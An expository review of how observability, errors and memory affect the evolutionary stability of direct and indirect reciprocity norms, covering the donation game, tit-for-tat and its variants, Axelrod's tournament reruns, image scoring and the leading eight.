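# How observability and memory decide which reciprocity norms are evolutionarily stable

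## The donation game, three kinds of error and the meaning of a stable norm

Reciprocity means answering help with help. In direct reciprocity, people help those who have helped them. In indirect reciprocity, they help those with a good reputation for how they treated others, so a helper may be rewarded by someone they never helped. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, describes indirect reciprocity as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours." He grants that this promise looks suspect, since it is not obvious why a third party should return a favor that someone else received.

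Both kinds of reciprocity rest on norms, which are shared rules about whom to help and how to judge those who help or refuse. Evolutionary game theory models how these rules compete. Each rule earns its followers some payoff, and rules with higher payoffs spread, either by inheritance or because people copy those who do well. Whether a norm persists once it is common depends heavily on what people can see of one another and how long they remember it.

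### The donation game

Most of the models use the donation game. Two players meet, and chance makes one of them the donor and the other the recipient. The donor may pay a cost c to give the recipient a benefit b, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. Take b = 3 and c = 1, a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 3. (Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, described a game with this ratio to the participants in an online experiment, by telling them that every gift would triple on its way to the recipient.)

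In a single round the donor's choice is between losing 1 and losing nothing. The dilemma is easier to see if two players each act as donor to the other at the same moment, which is how Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, write the game down. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player in the row earns:

| | The other helps | The other refuses |
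|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player refuses** | 3 | 0 |

Refusing earns exactly 1 more in either column, because it avoids the cost of helping and has no effect on what the other player does. So two players who each choose the act with the higher payoff both refuse and get 0, when each could have had 2 if both had helped. Helping benefits the helper only if it changes how others treat them later. In models of indirect reciprocity, this happens through reputation, because players go through many rounds with changing partners and almost never meet the same one twice.

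### Evolutionary stability

A strategy or norm is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone follows it, any rare alternative earns a lower payoff. In a large population where each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any round, players who all help every time earn an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 each per round. A lone refuser among them still receives help but never gives any, so it averages 1.5 per round. Refusing therefore spreads, and unconditional help is unstable. If everybody always refuses, each player earns 0 and a lone helper averages −0.5, so always refusing is stable.

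The word "lower" matters in that definition because newcomers who earn the same as everyone else can still spread. Consider discriminators, players who help recipients seen as good and refuse those seen as bad. If nobody makes mistakes and everybody starts with a good name, a population of discriminators always helps. A newcomer who helps everyone behaves identically and earns the same. Selection doesn't act against such newcomers, so their numbers can drift upwards until there are enough of them for a player who always refuses to exploit. The biologist John Maynard Smith's definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), allows such a tie only if the established strategy does better against the newcomers than they do against each other, which isn't the case here. For settings where errors occur, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact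 conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, require every rare deviant to earn strictly less.

A norm that is stable in this sense need not be a good one. Glynatsi and colleagues show that always refusing is stable under any assessment rule, because a good reputation brings no benefit when nobody acts on it. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) extends this result to group games, where always refusing is again stable under any norm and again sustains no cooperation.

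Stability also doesn't determine which norm a population will reach. Sigmund reviews models in which a discriminating norm competes with unconditional helpers and unconditional refusers. The population ends up either cooperating or refusing universally, depending on its starting mix. Norms that do not last can also help a population reach its final state. In the simulations of *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms*, 16 norms competed, and strict norms usually spread first before more tolerant ones replaced them.

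A claim that a norm is stable also depends on which rivals the proof covers. The best-known stability result concerns the leading eight, the eight norms found to keep cooperation high and stable when reputations are shared and errors are rare. Sigmund stresses that these norms resist players who *act* differently, but the original result does not cover players who *judge* differently.

### Action rules and assessment rules

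A norm consists of an action rule, which specifies whom to help, and an assessment rule, which determines how an observed act changes the donor's reputation. In most models, that reputation can only be good or bad. The distinction is useful because the two rules can conflict. An action rule may require a refusal that damages the donor's reputation under the assessment rule.

Researchers sort assessment rules by how much an observer has to know in order to apply them.

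- Under a **first-order** rule the observer needs only the donor's act. There are two possible acts, and each can count as good or bad, which makes 4 rules.
- Under a **second-order** rule the observer also needs the recipient's reputation. That gives four situations and 16 rules.
- Under a **third-order** rule the observer needs the donor's own previous reputation as well. That gives eight situations and 256 rules.

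Lee and colleagues count 16 possible action rules on top of this, since a donor may consider both players' reputations, which gives 4,096 norms. Second-order norms require observers to know much more than first-order norms do. To judge a refusal, an observer must know the recipient's reputation at the time, which came from an earlier act toward somebody else, whose reputation mattered in turn.

Four norms recur in this literature. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) presents them together. The entries below give the donor's new reputation.

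| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

All four norms agree about good recipients. They differ only in the two right-hand columns, and the four rows cover every way of filling those columns in. Image scoring is first-order because it judges an act the same way whoever the recipient is. The other three are second-order. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) describes simple standing as the most generous of the family and shunning as the most intolerant.

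An example illustrates the last column. Ben has a bad reputation. Anna, a discriminator with a good reputation, meets him as donor and refuses to help, as her action rule requires. Under image scoring, this makes Anna bad too. When Clara next meets Anna, Clara refuses to help and also becomes bad, so both have lost their good reputations by following their action rule. Under simple standing and stern judging, Anna keeps her good reputation. This is called justified defection, which means refusing to help someone with a bad reputation without losing one's own good one. Under shunning, Anna becomes bad whether or not she helps, because chance paired her with Ben.

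### Three kinds of error

If discriminators never made mistakes and all began with good reputations, nobody would ever get a bad one, and the two right-hand columns of the table would never be used. Errors bring those columns into play, so modelers have to specify exactly which errors can occur.

An *implementation error* occurs when a donor means to help but fails to, perhaps for lack of resources. Its rate is μe, and the usual assumption is that a donor who means to refuse always does. A *perception error* occurs when an observer mistakes a refusal for help, at rate ε. Glynatsi and colleagues justify including this error by noting that refusers have a reason to misrepresent what they did. Some models also let observers mistake help for refusal. An *assessment error* occurs when an observer assigns the opposite of the reputation the norm calls for, at rate μ. If the norm calls for a good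 reputation with probability R, the donor gets one with probability (1 − μ)R + μ(1 − R).

Suppose all three error rates are 5 per cent and the recipient is good. A donor who refuses to help should be judged bad. She is judged good if the observer misreads the act but assesses it correctly, or reads it correctly but makes an error in assessing it, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 10 per cent. A donor who intends to help is judged good about 91 per cent of the time. Intending to help therefore raises the chance of a good reputation by 81 percentage points, compared with 100 if there were no errors. In general the increase is (1 − ε)(1 − μe)(1 − 2μ). The factor 1 − 2μ reaches zero when μ is one half, at which point reputations are random.

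All three errors therefore weaken the same incentive. An implementation error also changes the payoffs of the round, since the recipient does not receive the 3 and the donor keeps the 1. Errors of perception and assessment change only the record of that round.

### Four things "observability" can mean

Papers on this subject often say that cooperation needs actions to be observable, and they do not all mean the same thing.

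The simplest meaning of observability is *how often* anyone sees an act. In *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, an interaction is public with probability p and otherwise private. Somebody always observes a public interaction and observes a private one with probability q, so observers see a share p + (1 − p)q of all interactions. If half of all interactions are public and observers see a fifth of the private ones, the share is 60 per cent.

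Sigmund points out that q has stood for two different quantities. In early work it was the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and donors treated recipients they knew nothing about as good. In later work it is the probability that a player sees somebody's latest act, and a player who misses the act keeps their old opinion. A low q in the early sense lets refusers pass as good, while a low q in the later sense leaves players with outdated opinions, both favourable and unfavourable. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* uses something close to the early sense, but applies it to the observer as well as the donor, so the observer may not know who deserved help.

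Observability can also mean how accurately observers see, which ε represents. Observation can be frequent but inaccurate, as in a village where everyone watches everything through fog.

Models also differ in *whether observers agree*. Under public assessment, everyone holds the same opinion of each person; under private assessment, each observer forms an opinion that may differ from others'. Murase and Hilbe measure agreement by hG, the chance that a second observer thinks a person good, given that a first one does. If 80 per cent of all opinions in a population are favourable and opinions are independent, Anna's good opinion of Ben does not change the chance that Clara thinks well of him, so hG is 0.8. If opinions are fully shared, hG is 1. Accurate observation does not guarantee agreement. Two observers who apply stern judging can both see the same refusal correctly and still reach opposite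 verdicts because one thought the recipient good and the other thought the recipient bad.

The final meaning is *how long records last*. In most of the models, a reputation reflects only the latest observed act. Sigmund calls this an obvious weakness, since people who have watched somebody cooperate for years do not usually drop their good opinion after one refusal. Tateishi and Imada told participants what recipients had done in their last five turns as donor. Lengthening a record differs from making it more accurate or sharing it more widely, and there is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect.

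### Three things "forgiving" can mean

The word "forgiving" causes similar trouble, and the confusion is worst over stern judging.

Generosity can mean helping somebody after a refusal, when the usual rule would be to refuse in return. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, call this action generosity and model it as a fixed probability of helping where the norm prescribes refusal. They distinguish it from assessment generosity, a fixed probability of assigning a good reputation where the norm prescribes a bad one. Under stern judging, an observer with assessment generosity is equally likely to excuse a donor who helped a bad recipient and a donor who refused a good one.

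"Forgiving" can also describe how observers treat those who help the bad, which is the third column of the table of norms. A donor who helps Ben gets a good reputation under image scoring and simple standing, but a bad one under stern judging and shunning. By this measure stern judging is harsh, since it treats giving up 1 so that Ben gains 3 as an offence.

But a norm can also be called lenient if bad players recover quickly, and stern judging is lenient in this sense. If Ben helps one good recipient, at a cost of 1, he is good again, however many times he has refused before. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), which gave the norm its name, describes both its leniency and its harshness as "prompt forgiving and implacable punishment". *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017) notes that a bad player can also become good by refusing to help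 another bad player.

Under all four norms in the table, not only stern judging, one act of help to a good recipient restores a bad donor, because none of them considers the donor's previous reputation. The norms differ when the next recipient is bad. Suppose Ben has become a discriminator, so he refuses bad recipients. Under stern judging or simple standing, that refusal restores him, so (errors aside) he is good after his next turn as donor whoever he meets. Under image scoring and shunning, he stays bad until he helps a good recipient, which takes five turns on average if only one player in five is good.

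Very slow recovery needs either a longer record or a third-order rule, under which observers can hold a donor's past against them. Four of the leading eight do this mildly. Under these rules, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, but a bad donor who does the same stays bad. Under two of these four, helping the bad recipient would not restore the bad donor either, so the donor has to wait for a good recipient. Slow recovery has an advantage as well as a drawback. Glynatsi and colleagues show that the longer a bad reputation tends to last, the more a good one is worth, which gives donors more reason to help in the first place.

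## Models of two partners who remember each other

A bad reputation that lasts gives donors a stronger reason to help, but it also prolongs the damage when somebody gets one by mistake. The same trade-off arises in direct reciprocity, where two players meet repeatedly and respond only to what the other has done to them. Models of direct reciprocity usually assume that both players see every act. They vary how often an act goes wrong and how many past rounds a player takes into account.

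### Why repetition makes help pay

Suppose Anna and Ben play the simultaneous version of the donation game. After each round, they play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. Ben plays tit-for-tat, so he helps in the first round and then copies Anna's previous move.

If Anna refuses once and then goes back to helping, she saves c. Ben refuses her in the next round, if there is one, so she loses b with probability δ. Refusing therefore leaves her worse off on average when δb > c, or equivalently when δ > c/b.

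With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. A pair at that threshold plays only 1.5 rounds on average, so even short relationships can support help. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) obtains the same threshold from the payoff of a player who never helps. Most of the models below treat the relationship as endless and use the average payoff per round.

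### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Now suppose both play tit-for-tat, and in some round Anna means to help but fails. Ben copies the refusal in the next round, while Anna, who saw Ben help, goes back to helping. In the round after, Anna copies Ben's refusal and Ben copies Anna's help. They keep alternating until another error occurs, which may restore mutual help or may leave both refusing. Only a further error can then end the mutual refusal.

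Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, find that when an error can turn either act into its opposite, the long-run payoff to each of two tit-for-tat players is the average of the payoffs from the four possible outcomes of a round. Each player helps in half of all rounds. If help gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper, each player earns an average of 1 per round, compared with 2 if both always helped.

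This result does not depend on the error rate. If each act goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, the first error comes after about 50 rounds. At one in a million, it comes after about 500,000, but the feuds that follow last proportionally longer. Rare errors are therefore harmless only if the pair stops interacting before the first one. Tit-for-tat does even worse if errors can only turn help into refusal, as models of indirect reciprocity usually assume. No error can then turn a refusal back into help, so both players eventually refuse in every round.

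### Forgiveness and its ceiling

A player of generous tit-for-tat always returns help, but after a refusal still helps with some probability q. The two important calculations are how much forgiveness a pair needs and how much it can allow before refusing help becomes the better strategy.

For the first, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, provide the error model. If a player intends to help with probability p and errors occur at rate e, the player actually helps with probability (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). Write p′ for the actual chance of help after the partner helped, and q′ for the chance after the partner refused. If each player helps in a share x of rounds, then x = p′x + q′(1 − x), which gives

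x = q′ / (1 − p′ + q′).

For tit-for-tat with 1 per cent errors, p′ is 0.99 and q′ is 0.01, so x is 50 per cent. Forgiveness of 1/3 raises q′ to about 0.34 and x to 97 per cent. Most of that gain needs only a little forgiveness, since forgiveness of 1/10 already raises x to about 92 per cent.

Forgiveness also weakens the threat that keeps Anna helping. If she refuses Ben once, he now refuses her in the next round only with probability 1 − q. In an endless relationship she saves c and loses (1 − q)b, so refusal does not pay as long as

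q ≤ 1 − c/b.

If the relationship may end, the ceiling on forgiveness drops to 1 − c/(δb). With b = 3 and c = 1, players in an endless relationship can forgive up to 2/3 of refusals. At that level they would help in 98.5 per cent of rounds, so there is little to gain from forgiving as much as possible. The ceiling matters more when b is closer to c. If b is only 10 per cent larger than c, players can forgive about 9 per cent of refusals, and with 1 per cent errors they still help in roughly nine rounds out of ten.

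When players make errors, generous tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only if players forgive at exactly the ceiling rate, which errors push a little below 1 − c/b. If Ben forgives less than that, Anna does best by always helping him, because even a refusal in retaliation loses her more than it saves. Unconditional helpers therefore do slightly better than the generous tit-for-tat players around them, and they spread. If Ben forgives more, Anna does best by never helping. At the ceiling, all her possible strategies earn the same. Newcomers then do no worse than anyone else, so generous tit-for-tat doesn't meet the strict definition of evolutionary stability.

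Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe found a corresponding cycle in simulations of 100 players. Players close to tit-for-tat displaced refusers, and forgiveness then drifted upwards. Once it passed the ceiling, the refusers came back. Over the whole run, players helped 52 per cent of the time when b/c was 3 and 98 per cent when it was 10.

### Win-stay lose-shift and grim strategies

Win-stay lose-shift also recovers from errors, but without random forgiveness. A player using it repeats their last act if the partner helped and changes it if the partner refused. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations.

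Suppose Anna and Ben both follow this rule and Anna refuses to help once by mistake. She received help without giving any, so she refuses again in the next round. Ben helped and got nothing, so he switches to refusing. Both have now been refused, so they both switch back to helping two rounds after the mistake.

The round of mutual refusal also deters deliberate cheating. A player who refuses once saves c but loses b − c in the next round, so refusing leaves the player worse off if b > 2c. The same condition applies to a player who always refuses. A win-stay lose-shift partner helps every other round against such a player, who therefore averages b/2 per round, compared with b − c from mutual help. With b = 3 and c = 1, these payoffs are 1.5 and 2. Tit-for-tat players instead stop helping a refuser after the first round and can deter refusal whenever b > c, given enough rounds.

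Another advantage of win-stay lose-shift is that it keeps out unconditional helpers, which can drift into a population of tit-for-tat players and open the way for refusers. When a win-stay lose-shift player accidentally refuses an unconditional helper, the player benefits and keeps refusing until another error occurs. Unconditional helpers therefore do worse and die out.

Imhof and colleagues modelled competition among four strategies: always helping, always refusing, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. In large populations with rare mutation, win-stay lose-shift took over if b/c was above 2, and refusal did if it was below. With 10,000 players, the long-run share of win-stay lose-shift rose from 6 per cent at a ratio of 2 to 96.5 per cent at a ratio of 2.5. Tit-for-tat never prevailed, but without it win-stay lose-shift needed a ratio above 3 to take over, because refusers exploit the first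 win-stay lose-shift players in every second round. Tit-for-tat players can establish themselves among refusers much more easily, and win-stay lose-shift then displaces them.

All of this assumes that both partners act at the same time. If Anna and Ben take turns and both use win-stay lose-shift, Ben answers Anna's slip with a refusal, and Anna then helps because both have just refused. Ben has now received help after refusing, so he refuses again, and the pair ends up with one act of help in every three. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) compares the two settings for players who remember only each side's latest act. With simultaneous moves, win-stay lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if errors are rare and b/c is large enough. With alternating moves and errors, helping can still be an equilibrium, but only if players randomize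 after mutual refusal, and none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable. This limits the strategy's appeal, since favours usually go one way at a time. Park and colleagues give the example of vampire bats that share blood.

A player using a grim strategy helps until somebody refuses and then always refuses. Without errors, this deters refusal under the same condition as tit-for-tat, δ > c/b. But if two grim players are paired, one mistaken refusal makes both refuse permanently, unless both happen to help by mistake in the same round. The table applies the error model of Baek and colleagues to pairs who share a strategy, act simultaneously and make errors 1 per cent of the time.

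| Strategy of both players | What follows one slip | Share of rounds in which each helps |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | They alternate until another error | 50% |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgiveness 1/3) | They alternate until one forgives | 97% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Both refuse once, then both help | 97% |
| Grim | Both refuse until both err together | 1.5% |

Grim does well only where errors are so rare that most relationships end before the first one, but selection does not always remove it elsewhere. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* gives total payoffs for a turn-taking game that correspond to b = 3, c = 1, a 5 per cent error rate and about 100 rounds. Two players of the strategy Forgiver, who answer a refusal with one refusal and then help again, earn 175 each. Two grim players earn 28 each, about a sixth as much. Grim is still stable once it is common, because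 a lone Forgiver among grim players earns −13 and every other alternative also earns less than 28.

### What a longer memory adds

The players described so far remember at most one round. A grim player also needs to remember only the last round, because it refuses to help after any round without mutual help. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a fixed opponent with a short memory.

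Suppose Anna bases her choices on the last thousand rounds and Ben bases his on only the last one. Ben reacts the same way to every history that ends in the same round. Averaging Anna's choices over those histories gives a strategy that depends only on the last round and produces every outcome just as often as her original one. Both players' payoffs stay the same, so Anna gains nothing from remembering the other 999 rounds.

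The proof covers one partner whose strategy stays fixed in an endlessly repeated game. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) shows that longer-memory strategies can outperform one-round strategies when a player must use a single strategy against several kinds of partner. This may be because a longer record helps the player work out which kind of partner they have. The theorem also doesn't imply that populations with short and long memories evolve alike, because a longer memory widens the range of strategies that a whole population can adopt.

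Press and Dyson's paper is better known for showing that some one-round strategies let a player fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the partner does. Generous tit-for-tat with its generosity at the ceiling is one of these strategies, and it holds the partner's payoff at the level of mutual help. Others are extortionate. In a game where mutual help gives each player 3 and mutual refusal gives each 1, one such strategy gives the extortioner 3.73 and the partner 1.91 when the partner always helps, and always helping is still the partner's best reply. Extortion makes a poor norm, though, because two extortioners get only the payoff for mutual refusal. Any gain above it would have to be several times larger for each than for the other, which is impossible.

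#### Partner strategies

The theorem simplifies stability proofs because a strategy that remembers n rounds need only be tested against rivals that remember n rounds. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) narrowed the set of rivals further for players who react only to the partner's last n acts. They looked for partner strategies, which are never the first to refuse and against which nobody can do better than by always helping. To test whether a strategy qualifies, it is enough to check rivals who repeat a fixed sequence of acts, such as help, refuse, help, refuse.

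That alternating sequence shows where the conditions come from. Suppose Ben remembers two rounds. Over each pair of rounds, the alternating player pays c once, and Ben helps with two probabilities, one for each order of the remembered acts. The player's total gain must not exceed 2(b − c), the gain from steady help, so the two probabilities may average at most 1 − c/(2b). The full conditions, for the donation game without errors, limit how often a player may help after each kind of record. In the longer sequences, H stands for help and R for refusal, oldest act first.

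| Rounds remembered | Partner's remembered acts | Highest average chance of helping | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One refusal | 1 − c/b | 2/3 |
| 2 | One refusal, either order | 1 − c/(2b) | 5/6 |
| 2 | Two refusals | 1 − c/b | 2/3 |
| 3 | One refusal, any order | 1 − c/(3b) | 8/9 |
| 3 | Two refusals, any order | 1 − 2c/(3b) | 7/9 |
| 3 | HRH and RHR | 1 − c/(2b) | 5/6 |
| 3 | HHR, HRR, RHH and RRH | 1 − c/(2b) | 5/6 |
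| 3 | Three refusals | 1 − c/b | 2/3 |

In every case, the player must also help with certainty if the record contains no refusal. The one-round condition is the same ceiling on generous tit-for-tat as before. The two-round condition rules out tit-for-two-tats, which refuses only after two refusals in a row. A player who alternates between helping and refusing never triggers that punishment and earns 2.5 points per round against tit-for-two-tats, half a point more than by helping every time.

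Glynatsi and colleagues proved that when players only count refusals, each refusal among the last n acts must lower the chance of help by at least c/(nb). At that minimum, the refuser loses c/n in expected benefit in each of the n rounds the refusal is remembered. The total loss is c, the same amount the refuser saved by not helping. A longer memory therefore spreads the minimum punishment over more rounds without increasing the total. With ten remembered rounds and b = 3, a single refusal need only reduce the chance of help to about 97 per cent for the next ten rounds.

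Glynatsi and colleagues simulated whether evolution finds such strategies, using 100 players who all refused to help at the start. Help became common only where partner strategies evolved, and longer memory increased it. The increase was much smaller when players could only count refusals, and an earlier version of the paper, by Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, had reported no increase for such players. The order of events apparently matters more in evolution than the equilibrium conditions suggest. The two-round condition treats recent and older refusals alike, yet the strategies that evolved punished recent ones harder. Random mutation rarely produces players who always return help, and among players who almost always do, prompt punishment proved more robust.

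#### Remembering payoffs

Players also need memory to decide which neighbours are successful enough to copy. Most models let them compare average payoffs over all rounds and partners, but Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe let them compare only the payoff from the latest round. This reduced help from 52 to 37 per cent at b/c = 3, and from 98 to 51 per cent at b/c = 10. The ceiling on forgiveness fell below one half however large the benefit, because a single round shows only whether a player who refused to help happened to go unpunished. When players recalled two or three recent payoffs, rates of help came close to those in the usual models.

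#### Large populations and maximum payoff

Most of these simulations use around 100 players and introduce new strategies one at a time. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) shows that the results depend heavily on these choices. With 1,000 players, 1 per cent of whom adopt a random new strategy each generation, one round of memory was enough for nearly full cooperation in the donation game. In the largest test of costs, cooperation remained high up to c/b = 0.997, where a gift is worth barely more to the recipient than it costs the donor. Only some other games required two rounds of memory, mainly those in which players do best by taking turns helping.

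In Nowak's explanation of the cycle of drift and collapse, frequent mutation supplies more tit-for-tat-like players to break up a population of players who refuse to cooperate. In large populations, it also maintains a mixture of reciprocal strategies, which slows the drift towards excessive leniency. This second effect is absent in small populations, where more mutation shortens the cooperative periods.

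The result depends on favourable assumptions. New strategies mostly have probabilities near 0 or 1, and cooperation falls sharply if the probabilities are spread evenly between them. Errors are also very rare, affecting one act in 10,000. The formula for generous tit-for-tat suggests why this helps. At c/b = 0.997 the ceiling on forgiveness is 0.003, which is 30 times the error rate, so a pair could still help in about 97 per cent of rounds. With errors of 1 per cent, the same forgiveness would leave them helping little more than half the time. Players need enough forgiveness relative to the error rate, and the benefit-to-cost ratio determines whether the ceiling allows that much.

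### Axelrod's second tournament, run again

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized around 1980. Entrants submitted programs to play a repeated game of this kind against one another. Each player got 3 points when both helped and 1 point when both refused. When only one refused, that player got 5 points and the other got 0. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won the first tournament against 13 other entries and the second in a field of 63. Axelrod credited its success to the fact that it was simple, never refused first, answered a refusal with a refusal, resumed helping once its partner did, and was not designed to outscore its partner.

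Neither tournament included errors. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original Fortran programs and reran the second tournament 25,000 times, since many entries made random choices. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. An entry by Otto Borufsen, third in the original ranking, won about 31 per cent, so different random numbers could well have given Axelrod another winner. Most entries moved by only a few places. Among the top entries, Danny Champion's program fell furthest, from second to twelfth, after Knight and colleagues fixed a bug in it that may or may not have affected the original result.

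They then reversed 1 per cent of all intended acts. The average rate of help fell from 75 to 65 per cent, several entries from the middle of the ranking rose to the top, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program fell too, but only to tenth. It plays much like tit-for-tat, with added routines that break off alternating retaliation and mutual refusal. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the partner has helped, and it stops helping partners who seem random or very uncooperative. These routines helped little in the error-free tournament and more once there were errors. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair to the other entrants, because many would have built in error correction if the rules had mentioned noise.

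In the noisy tournament, the winner helped in 61 per cent of rounds and tit-for-tat in 70 per cent, and programs that helped less than their partners tended to score better. This does not contradict the case for forgiveness, because playing against an identical partner is very different from playing in a field of 63 programs, some of them easy to exploit.

The mix of entrants also explains much of tit-for-tat's original victory. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* notes that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, so its total depends heavily on the other entrants. Entrants to the second tournament knew that it had won the first, and many wrote programs that would work well with it. When Knight and colleagues added up to four outside strategies to the original 63, tit-for-tat still won most of the resulting tournaments. When they added 209, it fell out of the top 16. Most of the leading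 strategies in that larger field had been developed by machine learning rather than designed by people. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, finished sixteenth.

The rerun supports some of Axelrod's advice, since its successful programs were mostly cooperative, retaliated when refused help and were willing to resume helping. His advice to keep strategies simple and ignore the partner's score holds up less well outside the original set of programs. Even a robust tournament winner need not be an evolutionarily stable strategy, because a tournament adds up points against a fixed list of opponents, while stability depends on what happens when nearly everyone plays the same way. Two copies of tit-for-tat cooperate with each other until one makes a mistake.

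## Models in which everyone shares one reputation

Direct reciprocity requires partners who meet again. When people rarely meet again, helping benefits the helper only through reputation. The simplest models of reputation assume public assessment, which means everyone holds the same opinion of each player. Observers can still misjudge an act, but they all share the same error.

### Image scoring

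In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave every player a public score. It starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player also inherits a threshold and helps only recipients whose score reaches it. Players with a very low threshold help everyone, and those with a very high threshold help nobody.

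In one simulation, 100 players had an average of 2.5 encounters each per generation, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Almost nobody met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity could play no part. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring, and after 166 generations every player had a threshold of zero. Such players help anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused, including players who have not yet had a chance to help. This result depended on players judging recipients. When players considered only their own score, less than 0.1 per cent of encounters ended in help.

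Nowak and Sigmund then simplified the model so that they could solve it. A player is good if their latest act as donor was to help, and bad if it was to refuse. Discriminators know a recipient's reputation with probability q, and they help when they don't know it. A population of discriminators can keep out players who always refuse only if

q > c/b.

A refuser saves c at each turn as donor but loses b only when the next donor knows about the refusal. The fraction q of people whose reputations donors know must therefore exceed c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1. Generations must also last more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average, so that refusals have consequences. With the same b and c, that threshold is two rounds if donors know everyone's reputation and five if they know half. Nowak and Sigmund compare their condition on q to Hamilton's rule, under which animals evolve to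 help relatives if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b.

Larger populations make it harder to know enough people. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies averaged 90 per cent of the population when it had 20 members, 47 per cent when it had 50 and 18 per cent when it had 100.

Even with perfect information, cooperation did not last once Nowak and Sigmund added mutation. Discriminators displaced refusers, unconditional helpers spread among the discriminators by drift, and refusers returned to exploit the helpers. Refusers sometimes succeeded only if they appeared rarely. When discriminators are slightly too few to deter refusal, a bad reputation does refusers little harm. But discriminators then do better than unconditional helpers, because they don't help refusers, and their numbers can recover in time to drive the refusers out. A long period without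 refusers gives drift time to reduce the discriminators beyond recovery.

### Why errors defeat it

In a population of discriminators who never make mistakes, unconditional helpers do only as well as everyone else, but errors give them an advantage. According to Tateishi and Imada, Leimar and Hammerstein raised this problem in 2001. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once errors occur.

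Under image scoring, anyone who refuses to help gets a bad reputation, whether they refuse out of selfishness or because the recipient does not deserve help. Suppose Ben has a bad reputation because he once failed to help by mistake. A discriminator, who helps only people with good reputations, refuses to help him. She keeps the payoff c that she would have given up by helping, but her own reputation becomes bad. An unconditional helper gives up c and keeps a good reputation, which is worth more than c whenever reputations matter enough for anyone to help at all. Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation is stable under standing, a norm that excuses refusals to help the undeserving, but observers then need to know more than whether the donor helped.

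Image scoring works better if donors can choose whom to help. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) let donors give to any member of their group or to nobody. Random pairing produced the familiar cycles, while partner choice produced almost maximal cooperation. If Ben has refused to help others, a donor can help Clara instead, which avoids rewarding Ben without having to refuse anyone. The failure of image scoring therefore depends partly on the assumption that each donor is randomly assigned one recipient. The models below also make this assumption.

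### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for norms that could do better by checking every combination of a third-order assessment rule and an action rule. In papers published in 2004 and 2006, they identified the leading eight. Glynatsi and colleagues summarize what these norms share in four principles:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good by doing so.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
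- Good donors refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- Bad donors can become good again by helping good recipients.

Image scoring and shunning both violate the third principle. The principles leave three judgements open, so there are eight norms. Observers may approve or disapprove when a good donor helps a bad recipient, when a bad donor helps a bad recipient, and when a bad donor refuses to help a bad recipient. The table arranges the norms by these judgements and numbers them as researchers do.

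| What makes a bad donor good again after meeting a bad recipient | A good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good | A good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad |
|---|---|---|
| Only helping | L1, standing | L2, consistent standing |
| Either act | L3, simple standing | L5 |
| Only refusing | L4 | L6, stern judging |
| Neither act | L7, staying | L8, judging |

The open judgements all concern encounters with bad recipients. Such encounters are uncommon when errors are rare, so these judgements have little effect on how much people help. Under L1 and L2, a bad donor helps a bad recipient, because only helping can restore the donor's good reputation in that encounter. Under the other six norms, the donor refuses.

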